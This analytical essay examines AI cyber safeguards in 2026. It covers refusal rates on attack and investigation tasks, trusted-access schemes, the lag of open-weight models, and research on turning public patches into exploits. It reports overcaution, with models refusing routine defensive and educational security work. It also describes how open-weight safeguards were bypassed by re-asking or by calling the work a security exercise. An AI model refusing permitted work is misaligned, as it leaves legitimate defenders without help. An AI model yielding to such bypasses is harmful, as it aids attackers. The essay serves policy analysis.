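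*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models in July, giving each one 39 capture-the-flag attack challenges and 31 questions about recorded break-ins. Each model tried each challenge and question three times, and a refusal normally ended the attempt.

| Model | Attack challenges refused | Investigations with a refusal | Score on investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
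| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 | 93.9% |

These results suggest that the newer safeguards have little effect on people who investigate attacks but a large effect on people who practise them, including students and penetration testers. Fallback would reduce that effect, because Fable 5's fallback model, Opus 4.8, solved 76.2% of the attack challenges. Opus 4.8 also did better than Fable 5 on the investigations, but that comparison is less reliable because the data is public and Opus 4.8 scored half the points without access to any of the evidence.

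GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the attack challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after the testers verified their account with OpenAI. Verification probably explains most of the rise, because Sol had refused nine in ten challenges before. Something else may have changed as well, since Sol's score on the investigations fell to 78.8%, and verification shouldn't make a model worse at defence. An identity check seems to remove most of the safeguards' burden on this kind of practice, but it helped much less with the more advanced requests in OpenAI's own test of Daybreak Blue.

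### Complaints and replies

Security professionals began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its launch. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said it rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, found that asking for secure code triggered a downgrade, AIChief reports. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

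The list of benign uses that Anthropic published in July includes secure coding and incident response. If the company already considered those uses benign in June, these blocks were mistakes rather than intended policy.

The filter is unlikely to be a simple keyword filter, although Suiche suspected that it reacted to keywords. In Kassianik and colleagues' results, Fable 5 got through 88 of 93 investigations of ransomware and a hacked website without a refusal. For the 2024 models, Campbell and colleagues found that attack terms and mentions of permission predicted refusals only slightly better than guessing, while a measure of each question's overall meaning predicted them well. A classifier that doesn't rely on keywords can still be too broad if it treats everything that resembles an attack as an attack.

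The developers had expected their safeguards to hinder some legitimate work. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In September, OpenAI warned that Astra would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

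Anthropic's main defence is that strict safeguards let everyone else have the model sooner. When it loosened Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic said waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. This argument is reasonable when a model is new, but it gets weaker the longer the strict settings last.

### Have false positives fallen?

False positives have probably fallen since June, but the published figures don't show by how much. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because an intervention may be correct. Part of the drop also came from a policy change, since Anthropic had begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

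The system card for Fable 5.1 gives better evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic writes that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the July classifier increased them, even though it widened the safety margin for the more capable model. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

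### A stricter or a looser threshold

An invented example shows what a developer gains and loses by changing a classifier's threshold. Suppose users send 100,000 security requests, 100 of them harmful, and each false alarm delays a legitimate user by ten minutes.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
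| Working time lost | 167 hours | 833 hours |

The stricter threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but takes up 667 more hours, or about 44 hours for each additional request stopped. That is worthwhile if the typical request would have helped to shut down a hospital, but not if it would have revealed a flaw that any scanner can find. A developer might therefore choose a strict threshold for exploits and a looser one for code review.

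If a weaker model gives a usable answer whenever a legitimate request is blocked, and this cuts the time lost to two minutes per request, legitimate users lose about nine hours in total for each additional harmful request stopped.

### Who is left out

The calculation counts every lost hour equally, but some people can avoid the restrictions much more easily than others. A large bank has staff to complete an application and can use Mythos through Claude Security. An unpaid maintainer may have neither the time to apply nor the money for the paid plan that even Anthropic's lowest tier requires.

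Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but a solo consultant can't supply two certified testers if Anthropic asks for them. Independent researchers who hunt bugs for rewards have a similar problem, because Anthropic put bug bounties in its high-risk category in July and Daybreak Red is normally closed to individuals.

Students have little professional history to show, and those under 18 can't apply for Daybreak Blue. Anthropic classes education as benign, but learning to test systems involves attacking practice ones, and Fable 5 refused every request to do so in Kassianik and colleagues' study.

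Defenders outside the United States have also had to wait longer for access, although flaws in widely used software libraries threaten them just as much. When the export controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its international partners. In September, it released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations first.

People without trusted access still benefit when someone else finds and fixes a flaw in software they both use. But this doesn't help them secure code that only they use, or install the fixes.

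### Who should choose the defenders?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data, and that the two companies now help decide who gets it. By the time Fable 5 launched, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Both companies also sell security tools, so they may be deciding whether their own competitors and customers get access. OpenAI normally bars Daybreak customers from building their access into products, but Axios reported in August that OpenAI would let companies including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use its models in security products and services. A small competitor without such an arrangement is at a disadvantage, though OpenAI may have good reasons to trust large firms with this.

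Selective access looks better than the simple alternatives, because opening the strongest hacking abilities to everyone would give them to criminals too, and withholding them from everyone would leave defenders without them. Access has also widened. Anthropic's handpicked group had grown to more than 200 companies and governments by early June, and individuals have been able to apply since October. Anthropic's published evidence requirements leave less room for favouritism than private lobbying did.

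Developers could also reduce how often they have to decide which users get access. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. A request for secure code would do well on this test whoever sent it, so users wouldn't need to apply for permission to make one.

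The framework can't be used to decide whether to grant the maintainer's request for an exploit, because an intruder's request would get the same score. In such cases, someone still has to decide whom to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI could make those decisions easier to check by telling applicants why they were rejected, letting an outside body review disputed decisions, and publishing how many applicants they reject by country and organisation size.

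## Do restrictions help if attackers can use other models?

Restrictions on a model help only until attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. An intruder blocked by Anthropic can try a rival's commercial model, which has its own safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can monitor its use. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months. Restrictions on the closed models therefore give defenders roughly that long to prepare.

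### The objection

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren interprets this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's offensive skills from malicious users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). Saxe argues that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the leading models (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*).

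The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, that month. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Safeguards barely hindered the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some tasks, so the testers simply asked again a few times.

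Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' listed prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although it didn't get as far into the attack as Opus did.

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's safeguards were still weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience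 when they used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser in a test. They called the work a security exercise, and the model never refused.

### How long is the head start?

The main reply to the objection is that a delay of a few months can be valuable. The delay runs from the day a developer could have released an ability to everyone to the day an unrestricted model has it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. If GLM-5.3 matched it when Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, the delay was a little under five months.

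Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models both in general ability and on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability and measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a general figure. For cyber tasks, the sources are AISI's tests, an estimate by Lyptus Research reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and an October comparison by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

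| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
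| Barry | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap was 64 days at release and grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. Attackers therefore face the shortest gap when a new open-weight leader is released. If a new leader came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the gap would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109.

Raschka's figures probably understate the head start in cybersecurity. They measure general ability, and they compare open-weight models only with publicly available closed models. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

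A gap in months can also be expressed as a gap in ability. Lyptus Research measures models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human expert, and finds that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time, the leading closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(L / D)

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by 5.7 months, which is also the time it takes for the length of tasks models can complete to double. So when the best closed models could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours, open-weight models could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half.

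It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. The US centre CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But AISI warned that its result might not hold after the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and Barry's later figure is higher.

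Barry's estimate also conflicts with Anthropic's. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Fasano and colleagues consider the two models comparable at building exploits. Figures in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) support this view: GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

This disagreement matters less in December 2026 than it did in August. Even a seven-month gap starting in April would have ended in November. That month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still exploited most flaws in the company's own test after Moonshot removed attack material from its training. Any head start from restricting Mythos Preview has probably mostly run out. The question of a head start now applies to newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

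### Finding flaws and breaking hardened systems

The gap is much smaller for finding known flaws than for attacking well-protected systems. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically on cyber tasks, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, but trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits.

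Stopping a closed model from finding simple flaws therefore achieves little. The fact that weaker models matched Amazon's findings had already suggested this. Stopping it from writing exploits achieves more, because open-weight models seem much worse at that task. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model CAISI had tested by then, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, while Astra got a perfect score. However, contamination may have inflated Astra's score, and the two set-ups may differ.

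Long attacks are still difficult for open-weight models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. AISI found a wider gap on its simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders respond in the simulation, so real networks should be harder to attack.

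But an attacker can avoid some of this difficulty by reading published security fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before it ships. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out and asked it for an attack on that version.

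GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Its attack was a web page that copied a file from the visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, but the researchers had spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. An inexperienced attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation too.

Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second, undisclosed flaw as well as the published fix. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. An open-weight model can therefore already defeat a protected browser when it has a patch to start from.

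Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them too. This fits the idea that strong protections still stop attacks using open-weight models, but the researchers caution that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

### Do defenders use the time?

Mozilla is the best example of a defender that fixed bugs faster after getting access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla has paid security engineers and controls its own updates, so its speed is weak evidence of what a volunteer project could manage.

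Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If each took four hours to confirm and fix (an invented and probably optimistic figure), fixing 10,000 would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. The work is also unevenly distributed, because a few maintainers may receive hundreds of reports each. In August, OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the hundreds of flaws it had found in one operating system's kernel.

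Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security pays in credits for using Claude. Credits can help produce patches faster, but they don't give volunteers more time to review them. Some of the grants are for redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack, which could reduce the number of patches needed.

The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need to test an update on old equipment first. Skipping those tests to save time can break a working system, so faster patching has risks even when no attacker is involved.

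A patch can even help attackers if they build an exploit from it before users install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off.

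Many AI-written patches therefore give attackers many clues about flaws to exploit. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If developers publish a fix just after one release, an attacker who needs two days to write an exploit has about five days to use it before the next release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them sooner. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Following advice like this may matter more than another month of restrictions, because it shortens the time users are exposed whichever model the attacker has.

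### A weakness that no patch can fix

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used the same argument about time to explain why they were withholding research. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and that the public faced no immediate threat from them.

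The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations can't fix them by correcting a few lines of code and have to move to different cryptography. The companies recommend the US post-quantum standards, which were designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on different mathematical principles. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended, and to finish the critical ones first.

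The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so their models don't help users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is a good case for delay, because a published method would help attackers at once and defenders need months to respond. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could too. If open-weight models are also six or seven months behind in this field, they could catch up around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving, or sooner, since the discoveries date from "recent months". Organisations that start moving later would have less protection. Outsiders also can't judge how urgent the problem is, because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms.

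### Restrict, release or regulate?

People who want to restrict the strongest models until defenders catch up can point to Mozilla, which fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in a month while the public had no access to Mythos Preview. Their case would be much weaker if most of the 10,000 flaws Glasswing found were still unpatched on users' machines when GLM-5.3 came out. Knowing how many fixes users had installed by then would help more than another count of flaws found.

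Others want wide release because they think defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *When guardrails go wrong*, a DeepLearning.AI letter, argues that openness makes defence easier and cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a later letter, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the author's team. Both cases show that defenders need a model that will help them, but faster trusted access could also provide one.

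Supporters of open release can also cite the lack of known damage. Blanco cites the analyst Nathan Lambert, according to whom nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model. Anthropic discovers misuse of Claude by reading its own records, but Z.ai has no records of what attackers do when they run GLM-5.3 privately.

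It would count against wide release if break-ins rose through flaws that developers had fixed but users hadn't yet patched. Ament and colleagues showed that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals are carrying them out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides of this dispute. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

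The case for regulating all developers equally is that one unrestricted model can end the head start that other developers' restrictions provide. GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this because it had strong exploit skills and safeguards that Anthropic's testers easily defeated. Current US policy is far from treating developers equally. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

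American rules alone would probably not delay attackers much. On Raschka's general index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, while the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A US ban would have removed the weaker of the two and left attackers with the stronger. If Chinese developers kept releasing such models under any foreseeable rules, equal regulation would fail at its main purpose. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one of them will hold back weights for security reasons, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting checks that OpenAI and Anthropic impose. To give defenders months of extra time, an agreement would have to include China and cover what happens after the weights are public, when no developer can take them back.
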